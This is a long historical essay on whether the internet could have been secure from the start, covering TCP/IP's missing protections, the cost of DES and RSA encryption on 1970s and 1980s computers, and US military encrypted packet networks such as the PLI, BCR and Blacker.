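# Could the Internet Have Been Built Secure from the Start?

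## What the early internet left unprotected

The internet is a worldwide system of computer networks that exchange data under shared rules, or protocols. Researchers working for the US Department of Defense designed its two core protocols, TCP and IP, in the 1970s. Neither protocol encrypted data or checked who had sent it. Engineers added protections gradually, and a large industry now sells defences against the attacks that those protections don't stop. Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019) cited an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the world would spend more than $124 billion on information security that year. Only part of such spending makes up for weaknesses in the protocols.

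Even people who were there disagree about whether the designers could have built the protections in from the start. Some say the work would have taken too long and put users off. Others say they did design secure versions, which the public never got to use. The answer is also relevant to a newer argument about whether companies should release AI systems before the safeguards are ready.

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, an experimental network that the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) started in 1969 to connect research computers. It had 15 nodes by 1971 and 37 by 1973. Researchers developed TCP and IP to connect the ARPANET to other networks, some of which ran over radio and satellite links.

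### How a packet travels

Data crosses the internet in packets, small blocks that travel independently. Each packet starts with a header containing the addresses of its sender and its destination. Suppose a host (a computer attached to the network) in Boston is sending a file to a host in Los Angeles. TCP software on the first host cuts the file into pieces and numbers them. IP software adds the addresses and passes each packet to the nearest router, a machine that forwards packets. The router reads the destination address, looks up which of its neighbours is on the way there, and sends the packet on. The next router does the same.

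Packets can arrive out of order, or twice, or never. In *Designs for an Internet*, David Clark (2017) describes the network's service as "best effort" delivery, with no commitment on speed, delay or loss. Clark, an MIT computer scientist who has worked on the internet's design since the mid-1970s, points out that almost any communications technology can meet such a modest requirement. TCP corrects these delivery problems at the two ends. The receiving host puts the packets back in order and acknowledges them, and the sending host resends any data that the receiver has not acknowledged.

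### Four missing protections

This procedure does not keep a packet's contents secret. Anyone who controls a router or cable along the route can read them, as a postal worker can read a postcard.

A receiver also could not tell whether somebody had changed a packet on the way. TCP includes a checksum, a number that the sender calculates from the data and the receiver recalculates. It catches most accidental damage. But the calculation involves no secret, so an attacker who alters the data can calculate a new checksum to match.

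The third gap is that a host can put a false source address in a packet's header, which is called spoofing. This is possible because the sending host writes the source address itself, and routers need only the destination address to forward the packet.

The last gap is flooding. The network tries to deliver whatever anyone sends, and a host cannot refuse a packet until it has used up part of the host's connection. An attacker with enough machines can crowd out everyone else's traffic. Encryption closes the first of these gaps and, with suitable keys, the second and third. It does little against flooding, and may make a host easier to overwhelm if the host has to run a calculation on every packet before rejecting it.

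### Ciphers and keys

A symmetric cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and the receiver needs the same key to unscramble it. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, had a 56-bit key, so an attacker trying every key faced 2^56 possibilities, about 72 quadrillion. A shared key can also expose tampering. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and nobody without the key can produce the right tag for an altered message. Getting keys to the people who need them is harder. If every pair among n hosts has its own key, the network needs n(n − 1)/2 keys, which is 666 for the 37 nodes of 1973 and almost half a million for a thousand hosts. A key distribution centre (KDC) reduces the number. It is a server that shares one key with each member and issues a fresh key to any two members that want to talk, but everyone has to trust it and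 depends on it being up.

Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate without sharing a secret first. Each party has a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described the idea in print in 1976, and the next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised a working method, RSA. An RSA public key consists of two numbers, n and e, where n is the product of two secret primes. The sender turns a message m into c = m^e mod n, which is the remainder after dividing m^e by n. The owner of the private number d recovers the message as m = c^d mod n. With the toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the message 4 becomes 31, and 31 turns back into 4. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, because anyone who can split n into its primes can work out d. The owner can also apply d first, which produces a signature that anyone can check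 with the public key. A stranger cannot tell from the arithmetic whose key it is, so later systems use certificates, which are signed statements that a given public key belongs to a given name.

### Three moments when the design could have changed

In *The Contingent Internet* (2016), Clark argues that some kind of global computer network was bound to appear, but its form depended on choices. Three periods stand out when people could have made different choices about security.

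The internet's design years ran from about 1973 to 1978. Clark, Chapin and colleagues (1991) wrote in a memo on the internet's future that a small group of researchers had developed and tested the architecture in the late 1970s. A few people could still change the format of a packet header then, and hardly any machines would have needed new software. But the encryption algorithms DES and RSA appeared only towards the end of the period.

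In January 1983 the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP. Operators already had to install new networking software on their hosts by a deadline, so a security requirement could have been introduced without a separate disruption. That same year the military, worried by the network's growth, moved its nodes to a separate network, MILNET. As a result, the research network lost many of the users with the strongest reason to want encryption.

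The third period, from about 1988 to 1995, is the opening to commerce. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from host to host, caused the network's first widely reported security crisis. Public-key cryptography had been published more than a decade earlier, but the network was growing fast, and any new design would have had to replace or work with more machines each year. By 1995 the internet had 50 million users, according to Leonard Kleinrock, whose UCLA laboratory had received the ARPANET's first packet switch. Kleinrock recalled in *Governing* that the internet's builders had not foreseen its commercial use.

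### Secure against what

Whether the internet could have been "secure" at any of these moments depends on the threat. Clark's book separates attacks on communication from attacks on the network itself, attacks on the attached hosts, and flooding. The Morris worm attacked hosts, partly through a debugging command that programmers had left in sendmail, a widely used mail program. Even perfect encryption on the network would not have stopped it. In *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, a discussion on a mailing list for internet history, Bill Ricker (2026) recalled that specialists at MITRE, a research organisation that advises the US military, were split between those who trusted cryptography and those who trusted a provably sound operating system. Ricker's colleagues concluded that neither was enough.

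The date matters as much, because nobody outside secret agencies could have put public-key cryptography into a 1974 design. Every protection also required equipment or computing time, caused delays, or lost users. Evidence can settle a question as specific as whether every ARPANET host could have encrypted its traffic against wiretappers in January 1983 without buying an extra device. Much of the disagreement among the designers comes from answering different questions of this kind.

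### What the designers remember

Vint Cerf, who designed TCP/IP with Robert Kahn, has given the best-known defence of leaving security out. In the South China Morning Post's *The internet was born with two major flaws*, Cerf said he had been working on the protocols for five years and wanted to see them run. He needed versions for several operating systems and a date for the changeover, and stopping to integrate public-key cryptography would have delayed this work. He also argued that many users were students, who might have lost their keys and locked themselves out, and that the network might never have caught on. Cerf added that security "is retrofittable into the internet", and gave the encryption of web pages as an example.

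Cerf's argument about time is stronger than his argument about students. He knows first-hand how pressed he was for time, but he was guessing about what students would have done with keys, and he said he did not know whether it would have worked out. Both arguments also concern public-key cryptography, so neither rules out a symmetric cipher with a key distribution centre and software that handled the keys so that students never saw them.

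Other veterans describe a network that seemed to have no enemies. Alex McKenzie worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), the firm that built the ARPANET's packet switches. He told Xconomy that the team thought it was building a prototype and expected the builders of a later network to learn from its mistakes. David Walden, a colleague, said that anyone who misbehaved at one of the sites would have lost their job. Yet at least one group did discuss a safeguard and rejected it. The computer scientist Peter Denning recalled a January 1972 seminar at the University of Colorado where participants debated whether the network should identify senders, much like caller ID. Denning said most participants opposed the idea because they thought people had a right to be anonymous.

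Stephen Kent, also of BBN, rejects the idea that the early builders gave security little thought. When a participant in a 2013 standards discussion described the early internet as a research project with minimal security concerns, Kent (2013), in *politics and the ietf*, replied that the Defense Department was paying for most of the work and that wiretapping by foreign states was a concern from early on. The department did not trust encryption in ordinary software, so it used encryption hardware that sat between a computer and the network. Kent conceded that these devices had little appeal for businesses, let alone households. The historian Bradley Fidler similarly told Xconomy that the story of a trusting community is "not wrong, but it's incomplete", because the military was developing encrypted networking in parallel and the results never reached the civilian network in time. The newsletter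 Keyed In, summarising work by Fidler and a co-author, DuPont, reports that encryption did not matter much to the civilians and added complexity.

On this account the civilian designers had little reason to ask for encryption, but David Reed, who helped design the early protocols, remembers wanting it and being overruled. In a passage that Boing Boing (2002) reprinted, Reed wrote that quite a few of the designers came from computer security research and did their best to make the architecture secure. He added that, according to what he had heard from others, the National Security Agency (NSA) warned DARPA off. Reed had made a similar complaint a year earlier, and Atkinson (2001) answered in *Reed's views* that the Defense Department had itself developed encryption for IP, but that high cost and a different threat environment had limited its use in the 1980s.

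An older interview gives some support to Reed's point about backgrounds. In *Interview of Dave Clark* (Pelkey, 2010), recorded in March 1988, Clark traced a 1973 doctoral thesis to work on secure systems. The interview took place eight months before the Morris worm, so the worm cannot have influenced his memory.

Most of the testimony is from much later, and the veterans' mailing-list discussion in May 2026, which Ricker joined, shows how far it can be trusted. Brian Carpenter (2026), formerly of the physics laboratory CERN, asked when people had begun to take security seriously. He remembered elementary attacks at CERN from about 1986, and security sections becoming normal in standards documents around 1989, though most were weak for years afterwards. Greg Skinner (2026) thought the worm had raised awareness among protocol designers. John Day (2026) said security work on OSI, the main rival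 to TCP/IP, began in "probably 1982", four years after the OSI project started.

Some of these memories could be checked. Steve Crocker (2026) recalled becoming the first head of the security area at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets internet standards. Carpenter used the IETF's list of past members to date this to October 1989, which Crocker confirmed. Barbara Denny (2026) dated the founding of CERT, a centre that responds to computer attacks, to 1998, and a few hours later corrected the date of its coordination centre to November 1988. Cerf was shown links to old press coverage, including a 1995 article that quoted him, and replied that he did not remember "that quote".

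A ten-year error is enough to move an event from one of the three decision periods to another, so an unsupported date deserves little weight. Participants are more reliable about what they themselves proposed or worried about. They have no special knowledge of what would have happened on a network nobody built, and those without a security clearance could not have known about the secret work.

In *Separation of TCP and IP* (2022), Karl Auerbach describes his secret work with a group at SDC, a contractor, that was trying to add encryption to an early version of TCP for an intelligence agency. In 1974 the group decided to split TCP into an upper part, which kept data in order, and a lower part, which moved packets, with an encryption layer in between. Secrecy rules prevented them from publishing. Auerbach has a photograph of a blackboard on which, by his account, he and Cerf sketched the scheme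 on New Year's Eve 1974, though the writing is hard to read. He also says the group tended to use ciphers like DES, which became a standard only in 1977, so his message may mix the first design with systems the group built later. Even so, it is good evidence that Cerf had seen a place for encryption in TCP well before the design was final. The blackboard sketch could not show how much the encryption layer would have slowed down an ordinary computer.

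## What encryption cost on 1970s and 1980s computers

A public estimate of that slowdown existed by May 1976, while researchers were still designing TCP and IP. *Encryption-Based Protection Protocols for Interactive User-Computer Communication* (Kent, 1976) describes a complete system for protecting traffic between a user's terminal and a distant host. The work was Stephen Kent's master's thesis at MIT, and ARPA paid for part of it. Kent thanked David Clark for reading portions of the thesis and David Reed for discussing it, so at least two people who shaped the internet's protocols probably knew the figures.

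### Kent's test on Multics

Kent assumed that an enemy computer in the middle of the connection could copy, delay, alter, delete or invent messages. The system had to keep the contents secret and detect any tampering or blocking. It used a block cipher, which encrypts data in pieces of a fixed size (64 bits for DES). Each block held five or six typed characters, a four-bit code for the type of message, and a number, called an authenticator, that the receiver could check. Altering an encrypted block without the key would also scramble the authenticator, so a forgery had only about one chance in a million of being accepted.

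The authenticator and type code took up 25 to 35 per cent of each block, leaving the rest of the line's capacity for the user's data. Kent thought this hardly mattered for typing, since nobody types fast enough to fill a line. It mattered more for output, which a host could send in bursts at full speed.

Kent tested the design on Multics, a large time-sharing system at MIT. The test ran Lucifer, an earlier IBM cipher, in software, which took about 4 milliseconds to encrypt or decrypt each 128-bit block. Three programs simulated the terminal's protection module, the intruder and the host's protection module, and a fourth ran the user's commands. The programs exchanged data over ARPANET connections while a person at the intruder's terminal deleted, copied, rerouted and forged blocks. The system detected the attacks and restored the connection where it could.

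Kent called the delays "unacceptably long" but mostly blamed the time programs spent waiting for their turn on the shared computer, and noted that the delays varied with the system's load. Encryption was not the main cause, since a short command and a short reply together needed four cipher operations, or about 16 milliseconds, which nobody at a keyboard would notice.

Software encryption would still have been too slow for a host serving its full load of users. A terminal receiving text at 2,400 bits per second displays about 240 characters a second. Kent's Lucifer blocks held up to 14 characters, so the host would have had to encrypt 17 blocks a second for that terminal, using 7 per cent of its time. Thirty such terminals would have needed two hosts just for encryption.

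Kent proposed adding a machine instruction that ran DES in hardware. Kent estimated that if the instruction took 5 to 50 microseconds, a large host would spend 50 to 100 microseconds on each 64-bit block, or 9 to 20 microseconds per character. The same thirty terminals would then use 6 to 14 per cent of one host. Kent concluded that the delay would be negligible, but Multics did not have the instruction, so this part of the thesis is an estimate.

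### The load on one processor

The same estimate gives the share of a processor needed to encrypt all the traffic on a line. That share is the time per block multiplied by the number of blocks per second, which is the line's speed in bits per second divided by 64.

The ARPANET's main lines ran at 50 kbit/s. A full line carries about 781 blocks of 64 bits a second in each direction. At 50 to 100 microseconds a block, a host would spend only about 4 to 8 per cent of one processor's time on them. But Ethernet, which connected computers within a building in the 1980s, ran at 10 Mbit/s. A full Ethernet carries about 156,000 blocks a second, which would keep 8 to 16 large processors busy.

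The Ethernet figure is a worst case because many hosts shared one cable, so no single host had to encrypt all the traffic. Kent's format was also meant for typing, with a separate authenticator for every few characters. A file transfer can use much longer packets. A 1,000-byte packet contains 125 blocks but needs only one authenticator, which takes up well under 1 per cent of the packet.

Longer packets save processor time as well, though the cipher must still run on every block. Suppose that about 50 microseconds of Kent's estimate was for checking and bookkeeping, which the host now does once per packet. A full Ethernet carries 1,250 packets a second if each is 1,000 bytes long. If the cipher instruction takes 5 microseconds, the load falls from about 8 processors to 0.8. If it takes 50, the load falls only from 16 to 8. Whether a host could encrypt large amounts of data therefore depended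 on the speed of the cipher itself.

### DES in software

Most hosts had no cipher instruction and would have had to run DES as an ordinary program. Shankland (1984), in *DES encryption with encrypt(3C)*, complained to a Unix discussion group that the standard routine took 4 to 5 seconds of processor time per kilobyte on a VAX-11/780, a popular minicomputer. Encrypting data fast enough for a 1,200 bit/s modem would have taken about 60 per cent of the machine's processor time.

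The Unix routine was slow largely because its programmers had stored every bit in a separate byte. DES puts each block through 16 rounds, and in each round it looks up eight groups of six bits in tables. With one bit per byte, the routine needed thousands of operations per block just to assemble these groups. Programmers had little reason to speed it up, because Unix used a variant of DES to scramble passwords, and a slow routine made them harder to guess by trial and error.

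Matt Bishop wanted to test whether users at a NASA laboratory had chosen passwords that were easy to guess, so he rewrote the encryption routine to run faster (*An Application of a Fast Data Encryption Standard Implementation*, 1988). His version worked on whole groups of bits and looked up the results of several steps at once in precomputed tables. The time per block fell from about 28 milliseconds to 2.3 on a VAX-11/780, and from 14.5 milliseconds to 0.84 on a Sun 3/50, a desktop workstation.

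Four years earlier, at a 1984 conference, Davio, Desmedt and colleagues had reported a speed of about 150 kbit/s on the same model of VAX, over five times Bishop's, in *Efficient hardware and software implementations for the DES* (1985). Bishop estimated that hand-written machine code could cut the time by up to 40 per cent, which would explain only part of the gap. Bishop's figure is safer because Bishop described the timing method in detail, while Davio and colleagues gave their result in two sentences.

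The table converts these speeds into the number of computers needed to encrypt a full line's traffic in one direction, if they did nothing else. Kent's hardware estimate includes the bookkeeping, but the other rows cover only the cipher.

| Method and machine | Source | Speed (kbit/s) | Computers per 50 kbit/s line | Computers per 10 Mbit/s Ethernet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucifer in software, Multics | Kent | 32 | 1.6 | 310 |
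| DES with the proposed instruction, large host | Kent | 640–1,280 | 0.04–0.08 | 8–16 |
| Standard Unix DES, VAX-11/780 | Bishop | 2.3 | 22 | 4,400 |
| Fast DES, VAX-11/780 | Bishop | 28 | 1.8 | 360 |
| Fast DES, VAX-11/780 | Davio and colleagues | 150 | 0.33 | 67 |
| Fast DES, Sun 3/50 | Bishop | 76 | 0.65 | 130 |

Better programming made DES between 12 and 65 times faster on the same VAX. Anyone who judged encryption by the routine that came with Unix would have overestimated the computing time it needed by at least a factor of ten.

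Even small computers could encrypt data fast enough for a telephone line. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* lists 370 DES blocks a second, or about 24 kbit/s, for the 8088, the processor in the first IBM PC. At that speed, a PC would have spent 5 per cent of its time encrypting data for a 1,200 bit/s modem. But the book dates from the mid-1990s, and its figures may depend on programming techniques that few people knew when the PC came out in 1981.

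### DES chips

Special chips were much faster. Schneier's book lists the Am9518, a DES chip from 1981, at 1.3 megabytes per second, or about 10 Mbit/s. Eberle's *A High-speed DES Implementation for Network Applications* (1992) gives 14 Mbit/s for the same chip. Either speed is enough for 200 ARPANET lines or one Ethernet. A Western Digital chip from 1984 was slower, at 0.23 megabytes per second.

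A buyer also had to pay for the chip's circuit board and the software to operate it, and the host computer spent some time moving data in and out. Davio and colleagues described the DES hardware available in 1984 as "expensive or slow, and limited", though they gave no prices. For an organisation with dozens of different computers, fitting a board to each one could easily have been a bigger obstacle than the chip's speed.

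### Starting a session with public keys

Public-key operations were very slow. Rivest (1985), in *RSA Chips (Past/Present/Future)*, estimated that one RSA operation with 200-digit numbers took about two minutes on a microcomputer. At that rate, 5 bits per second, encrypting a page of text would have taken almost an hour. A practical system would have used RSA once per session, to send a fresh DES key, and DES for everything else.

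The sender could do much less work than the receiver. Rivest noted that a small public exponent such as e = 3 makes encryption about 300 times faster, because computing m^3 takes two multiplications, while a full-length exponent takes hundreds. This cuts the sender's time from two minutes to 0.4 seconds. The receiver cannot use a short private exponent, because an attacker could guess it. But the receiver knows the two secret primes and can calculate with each one separately, which is about four times faster on a microcomputer but still takes 30 seconds.

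A VAX was little better. *The Early Days of RSA*, Rivest's slides for a Turing Award lecture, puts RSA decryption on a VAX at around 30 seconds, without giving the key length. One user might put up with that wait before a long session, but it would have been impractical for a busy host. If 100 people logged in every hour, decrypting their session keys would have taken 50 minutes of that hour's processor time.

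Hardware could shorten the wait, but little was ready. In about 1977 Rivest and colleagues built a $3,000 circuit board that handled numbers of slightly over 300 bits, less than half the 664 bits Rivest recommended. They then designed a chip. The lecture slides give its time as 0.4 seconds, but Rivest reported in 1984 that the chip had never worked reliably. Sandia National Laboratories had a working pair of chips that took 0.8 seconds for 336-bit numbers. Samples of a commercial chip for full-size numbers, designed to take under 65 milliseconds, were due in mid-1985.

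Starting a session with a symmetric cipher took little computation by comparison. In Kent's design, the host and the user already shared a long-term key. The host sent a fresh session key in two encrypted blocks, and the terminal replied with one. Even the slow Unix routine would have processed all three blocks in less than a tenth of a second on a VAX. The main burden was giving every user and host a shared key beforehand, which took people's time more than the computer's.

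### Hosts and packet switches

The processing load of encryption also depended on which machines did it. If hosts do it, each host encrypts its own traffic and the packet switches do no extra work. A host that falls behind can send more slowly, and only its own users notice.

A network can instead encrypt each line separately, which also hides the addresses from wiretappers. Every switch must then decrypt each arriving packet and encrypt it again before sending it on. A switch with three 50 kbit/s lines, all busy in both directions, would have to process 300 kbit/s. That would take the full capacity of two VAXes, even at the speed Davio and colleagues reported, but about 3 per cent of the capacity of one Am9518. Software encryption was therefore realistic only for hosts, and switches needed encryption chips.

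Checking authenticators in the switches would have been harder still, because a switch would have needed a key for every host whose packets it checked. Checking one packet would have taken the same arithmetic in a switch as in a host, but a switch handled packets from many hosts at once.

### The price at each decision point

The computing demands of encryption differed across the three periods when the internet's design could have changed. In the design years, a large computer could encrypt a few terminal sessions in software, as Kent's test showed, but encrypting everything would have required hardware that hosts did not have. A designer in 1976 could reasonably have concluded that encryption was feasible in principle, but that somebody still had to build the equipment. Public-key cryptography was not feasible for ordinary use.

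By January 1983, when the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP, encryption had become much more practical. Chips that could encrypt faster than any ARPANET line had been available for more than a year. A VAX-class host could also have encrypted its traffic in software, if somebody had written good code for it. Bishop's DES code ran at 28 kbit/s on a VAX model that sites already had in 1983. A host that sent and received an average of 5 kbit/s would have spent about 18 per cent of its time on encryption with Bishop's code, or 3 per cent at the speed Davio and colleagues reported.

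That would have covered remote terminal sessions and electronic mail. Large file transfers would have slowed down, and encrypting at the line's full speed would have taken the processing power of between a third of a VAX and almost two VAXes in each direction. Smaller hosts would have struggled. Processors in 1983 were therefore fast enough to support symmetric encryption, at least as an option for the traffic that most needed it. Their limited speed was a good reason not to require encryption for every packet on every host, and a very good reason to avoid public-key operations at the start of every connection.

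From 1988 to 1995 computers became much faster, but so did networks. Bishop's Sun workstation could encrypt 76 kbit/s, less than 1 per cent of the capacity of the Ethernet it would typically be attached to. Hans Eberle compared a new DES chip with network links and, at 192 Mbit/s, the chip was faster than a 100 Mbit/s link but slower than a 1 Gbit/s one. A requirement to encrypt everything would in some ways have been harder to meet in 1992 than on the ARPANET of 1983, because people had grown used to fast local networks.

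Faster processors reduced the time encryption took. Mills (1994) compiled a table of how long different computers took to authenticate a message with DES. A VAX-11/780 took 985 microseconds, almost 100 times as long as the 10 microseconds on the fastest IBM workstations.

### When the cost stopped mattering

The slowness of encryption still influenced the design of IPsec, the standard for protecting individual IP packets that first appeared in 1995. Steven Bellovin, who took part in the work, recalls in *The Evolution of IPsec* that the designers wanted encryption to be available everywhere, but that computers were too slow to encrypt everything. He calls integrity-only protection, which exposes forged and altered packets but leaves the data readable, "a rational alternative" given how slow encryption was on 1995 hardware. US export rules also favoured this choice.

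The opposite shortcut, encrypting without an authenticator, proved dangerous. Bellovin found that an attacker could splice parts of encrypted packets together and get the receiving computer to decrypt somebody else's data. He now considers it a mistake that the first version of IPsec did not require integrity checks. A secure design in the 1980s would have had to allow for the computation needed for both encryption and authentication, as Kent had done in 1976.

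The processing burden of encrypting bulk data had largely disappeared by 2001. *Internet Security in my Crystal Ball*, a talk given that June (Bellovin, 2001), concluded that "Asymptotically, encryption is free." It reported that a 450 MHz Pentium II, an ordinary PC processor, could encrypt about 243 Mbit/s with AES, the successor to DES. That is 24 times the capacity of the old Ethernet and about 1,600 times the best reported DES speed on a VAX.

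Public-key operations still took considerably more computing time, and Bellovin expected that to continue. But they had also become faster. According to Rivest's lecture slides, RSA software reached 2,000 times its early speed, which would reduce the VAX's 30 seconds to 15 milliseconds. A person starting a session would no longer notice the delay, but it would still matter for a server starting hundreds of sessions a second.

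In 1984 Rivest predicted that chips would soon make cryptography so cheap that every system with sensitive data would need to use it. Cryptography did become cheap. But in the same 2001 talk, Bellovin observed that people used it "very rarely", even against attacks it could prevent, and pointed to the work of distributing keys and deciding whom to trust with them.

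## Encrypted packet networks the US military built

The US military began encrypting packets while researchers were still designing TCP/IP. By 1976, special devices could send encrypted classified data to each other across the ARPANET. The contractors who built those devices then built a version for TCP/IP, before the ARPANET adopted those protocols in January 1983.

The idea of an encrypted packet network was older than the ARPANET. Keyed In's *Edges and Ends* (2022) describes a 1964 plan by Paul Baran of RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, for a national network that could survive a nuclear attack. Baran wanted senders to encrypt every message, even trivial ones, so that a spy could not pick out the important ones. A second, cheaper layer of encryption on each line would protect the addresses. The ARPANET's civilian builders left out both layers.

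Stephen Kent, who had tested encryption on Multics as a student, joined BBN and worked on several of the military devices. In June 1996 he summarised their history on the IPsec designers' mailing list. *A Culture of Innovation* (Walden and Nickerson, 2011), a history of BBN by its own staff, reprints part of the message, and *Network Encryption*, a web page about patents, has a fuller version. The people on the list were looking for old designs that might invalidate some recent patents, so they had a reason to favour early dates. But BBN's reports from the 1970s confirm that work on the first devices was under way when Kent said it was.

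| System | Sponsor | Builder | Period | Source of keys | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Line Interface (PLI) | ARPA | BBN | Early 1970s; approved 1975 | Loaded by hand | Limited, on the ARPANET |
| Black-Crypto-Red (BCR) | ARPA | BBN and Collins Radio | 1975–1980; tested 1980–81 | Key distribution centre | Experimental |
| Internet Private Line Interface (IPLI) | DARPA and the Defense Communications Agency | BBN | Early to mid-1980s | Loaded by hand | A few delivered |
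| Blacker | NSA | SDC and Burroughs, later Unisys | Late 1970s to late 1980s | Central key management | In service from the late 1980s |
| SP3, a protocol | NSA | Several companies | 1986–1991 | Separate key protocol | Published specification |

### One packet through the PLI

The PLI stood between a host and its ARPANET packet switch. It consisted of two small computers with a cipher unit between them. Military engineers call equipment that handles readable secrets "red" and equipment that handles only encrypted data "black", so the computer on the host's side was red and the one on the network's side was black.

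Robert Bressler of BBN explained to Walden and Nickerson how a classified message travels from a host in one intelligence office to a host in another. The red computer separates the header from the data, pads the data to the maximum length and passes it through the cipher unit. The header bypasses the cipher unit. The black computer puts the readable header in front of the encrypted data and sends the packet to the switch, so the ARPANET can deliver it like any other. At the other end, a second PLI decrypts the data and passes the message to the receiving host.

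The padding made all messages the same length, because a malicious program on the host could have signalled a secret to an accomplice outside by sending long and short messages in a pattern. As a result, a short message took up as much of the line as a long one. Such a program might also have hidden data in the headers, so BBN limited how much the header path could carry. A wiretapper could still see which sites were exchanging packets, and when.

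Much of the engineering dealt with physical security rather than ciphers. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that an eavesdropper can sometimes use to reconstruct the data inside. Bolt Beranek and Newman's *Interface Message Processors for the ARPA Computer Network* (1974) describes a plan to put the two halves of the PLI in separate shielded cabinets, one above the other, each with its own power supply. Signals from the black half would reach the red half through optical isolators, which carry them as light, so that no electrical trace of the secret data could leak back. The operators' teletype would plug in only behind a cabinet door, which the rules would forbid opening while the PLI was running.

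In that 1974 design, data could pass from red to black only through the cipher unit, which conflicts with Bressler's memory of a separate header path. BBN may have added the path later. The PLI began as a way to imitate a private line between two fixed points, and a device with only one possible destination could have stored the address on its black side. According to Kent, the NSA approved a first version for limited use in 1975 and a more sophisticated one in 1976.

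The PLI's cipher unit was a KG-34, a government machine. People had to load the PLI's keys by hand, which Kent blamed on the restrictions on such equipment. Staff at both ends needed matching keys and had to synchronize their cipher units without using the network. That was practical for a few pairs of sites with staff who had security clearances, but each new device added work.

At least one customer used the PLI to save money. Howard Weiss, another participant in the 1996 discussion, recalled that the intelligence agencies' network, COINS, used PLIs to reach a distant site through the ARPANET because renting its own 50 kbit/s line was very expensive. COINS could not have sent its data unprotected, so its alternative to the PLI was a second long-distance line. A university willing to send its data unencrypted would not have saved money this way. Neither Weiss nor Kent gave the price of a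 PLI or the number in use. BBN developed it under a two-year, $6.7 million contract that also paid for running the whole ARPANET.

### BCR and automatic keys

BCR came much closer to a general solution. BBN and Collins Radio, a division of Rockwell, designed it for TCP/IP and used the first DES chips that the National Bureau of Standards certified. The devices got their keys automatically from a key distribution centre, which also controlled who could communicate with whom. Kent recalled in 2013 that BCR protected each connection separately and was a few years ahead of MIT's Kerberos, a widely used login system that also relies on a central key server.

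The project overlapped with the internet's design years. BBN's *Private line interface development. Packet network security* (1976) covers a quarter's work on both the PLI and end-to-end packet security, and BBN's *Private line interface development. Packet network security, volume 2* (1978) shows both still in progress eighteen months later. ARPA was funding BCR and TCP/IP at the same time, and BBN was working on both, so it is hard to argue that the internet's sponsors did not know packets could be encrypted. But BBN had not finished BCR in 1978, so they could not have copied a completed system into the internet's design that year.

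BCR is the best evidence that a TCP/IP network could have had encryption and automatic key distribution when the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP in 1983, without public-key cryptography. Kent wrote that BCR underwent "substantial performance testing" in 1980 and 1981 and that its sponsors then retired it. Neither Kent nor the BBN history reports the results, which might have shown whether BCR could keep up with a busy ARPANET line, how long a user had to wait for a key, and what happened when the key distribution centre failed.

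Some indirect evidence suggests that the tests went reasonably well. Kent mentioned that contractors built more DES devices for DARPA in the early 1980s to try out the newer version of IP and faster connections such as Ethernet. DARPA would have had little reason to pay for these if BCR had shown the approach to be hopeless. But engineers had deployed BCR only on a small scale, so the tests could not show how it would cope with hundreds of hosts belonging to different institutions.

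### The military's separate network

In 1983, the military moved its nodes off the ARPANET and into the new Defense Data Network. According to Xconomy, the new network consisted of MILNET for unclassified traffic and other networks for classified traffic. The Defense Communications Agency's *Defense Data Network Subscriber Security Guide* (1983) explains how planners decided what to encrypt.

The original plan was a single network with military-grade encryption on every line between switches, and more encryption between hosts to separate groups of users. A senior official then asked for alternatives, and staff from the agency, the NSA and three contractors spent the summer of 1982 comparing them for cost, performance, timing and risk. They chose to divide the network into a classified and an unclassified half, with gates between them. Classified packets could cross the unclassified half after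 a gate encrypted them a second time, but unclassified packets could never enter the classified half.

Every classified host would connect through an IPLI, which was a PLI updated for TCP/IP with a newer government cipher machine, the KG-84. Unclassified hosts would have no end-to-end encryption. DES devices would encrypt the lines between their switches within the continental United States, and KG-84s would encrypt the overseas lines. But anyone who controlled a switch could read the data inside it, and the line from a host to its switch would usually be unencrypted.

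The Defense Department planned to let its ordinary users do without encryption between hosts, even though it could give them orders, it had a budget for hardware, and its contractors had already built working devices. This weakens the case that the whole internet could have had end-to-end encryption in 1983.

The guide estimated that the agency would need 970 IPLIs at 475 sites for the classified half alone if the network attracted the largest likely number of users. Each IPLI kept a table of permitted addresses. It rejected outgoing packets for any host not in the table and checked the source address of each arriving packet against it. The standard that an IPLI had to meet included six person-months of attempted break-ins.

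The IPLI also still depended on people to deliver keys. In an emergency, operators could run the network from vans that served as mobile control centres. If a van did not already have the key for a group of users, its crew had to drive to a member of the group and collect it. Even on the unclassified lines, staff had to store the keys for the DES devices in a locked container that no more than ten people could open.

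BBN never delivered the planned number of IPLIs. Kent recalled in *Network Encryption* that it delivered a small number in the mid-1980s and that they "never saw real deployment". The IPLI was a stopgap in case Blacker was delayed, which it was.

### Why Blacker took ten years

The Defense Communications Agency expected Blacker to arrive in about 1987. Its planners hoped that automatic key distribution and tamper-proof cases would make large numbers of encryption devices much easier to manage.

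The NSA started the first Blacker project, a demonstration, in the late 1970s. SDC, the contractor where Karl Auerbach had worked on encrypting TCP, wrote the software, and Burroughs built the hardware. A second project, to develop a usable product, began in the early 1980s, and the devices did not enter service until late in the decade.

Blacker was a harder project than BCR because it was meant to let hosts with different levels of secrecy share one network. A single fault could have sent top-secret data to a machine not cleared to receive it. The NSA therefore wanted Blacker to meet A1, the highest grade in the Defense Department's scheme for rating secure computers, which required a formal mathematical specification of the design. A university or a business would not have needed that level of assurance, so BCR, which took about five years with a public cipher, is a better guide to how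 long a civilian device would have taken.

### Talking to unprotected hosts

Kent pointed out that a host behind a PLI, BCR, Blacker or IPLI could communicate only with hosts that had a compatible device, because these devices encrypted every packet the host sent. This was an advantage for classified data, since nobody could send a secret unencrypted by mistake. On the research network, it would have cut off the first sites to install encryption from almost everyone else.

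A civilian version would have required either every site to switch on the same day, as they did for TCP/IP, or devices that could encrypt some packets and let others through unencrypted. Kent thought the first high-grade military device that could do this was CANEWARE, which Motorola developed for the Air Force and which gained the feature in the late 1980s. John Linn, who worked on similar systems, wrote in a 1987 conference paper that protected hosts handling unclassified information would often need to communicate with unprotected ones.

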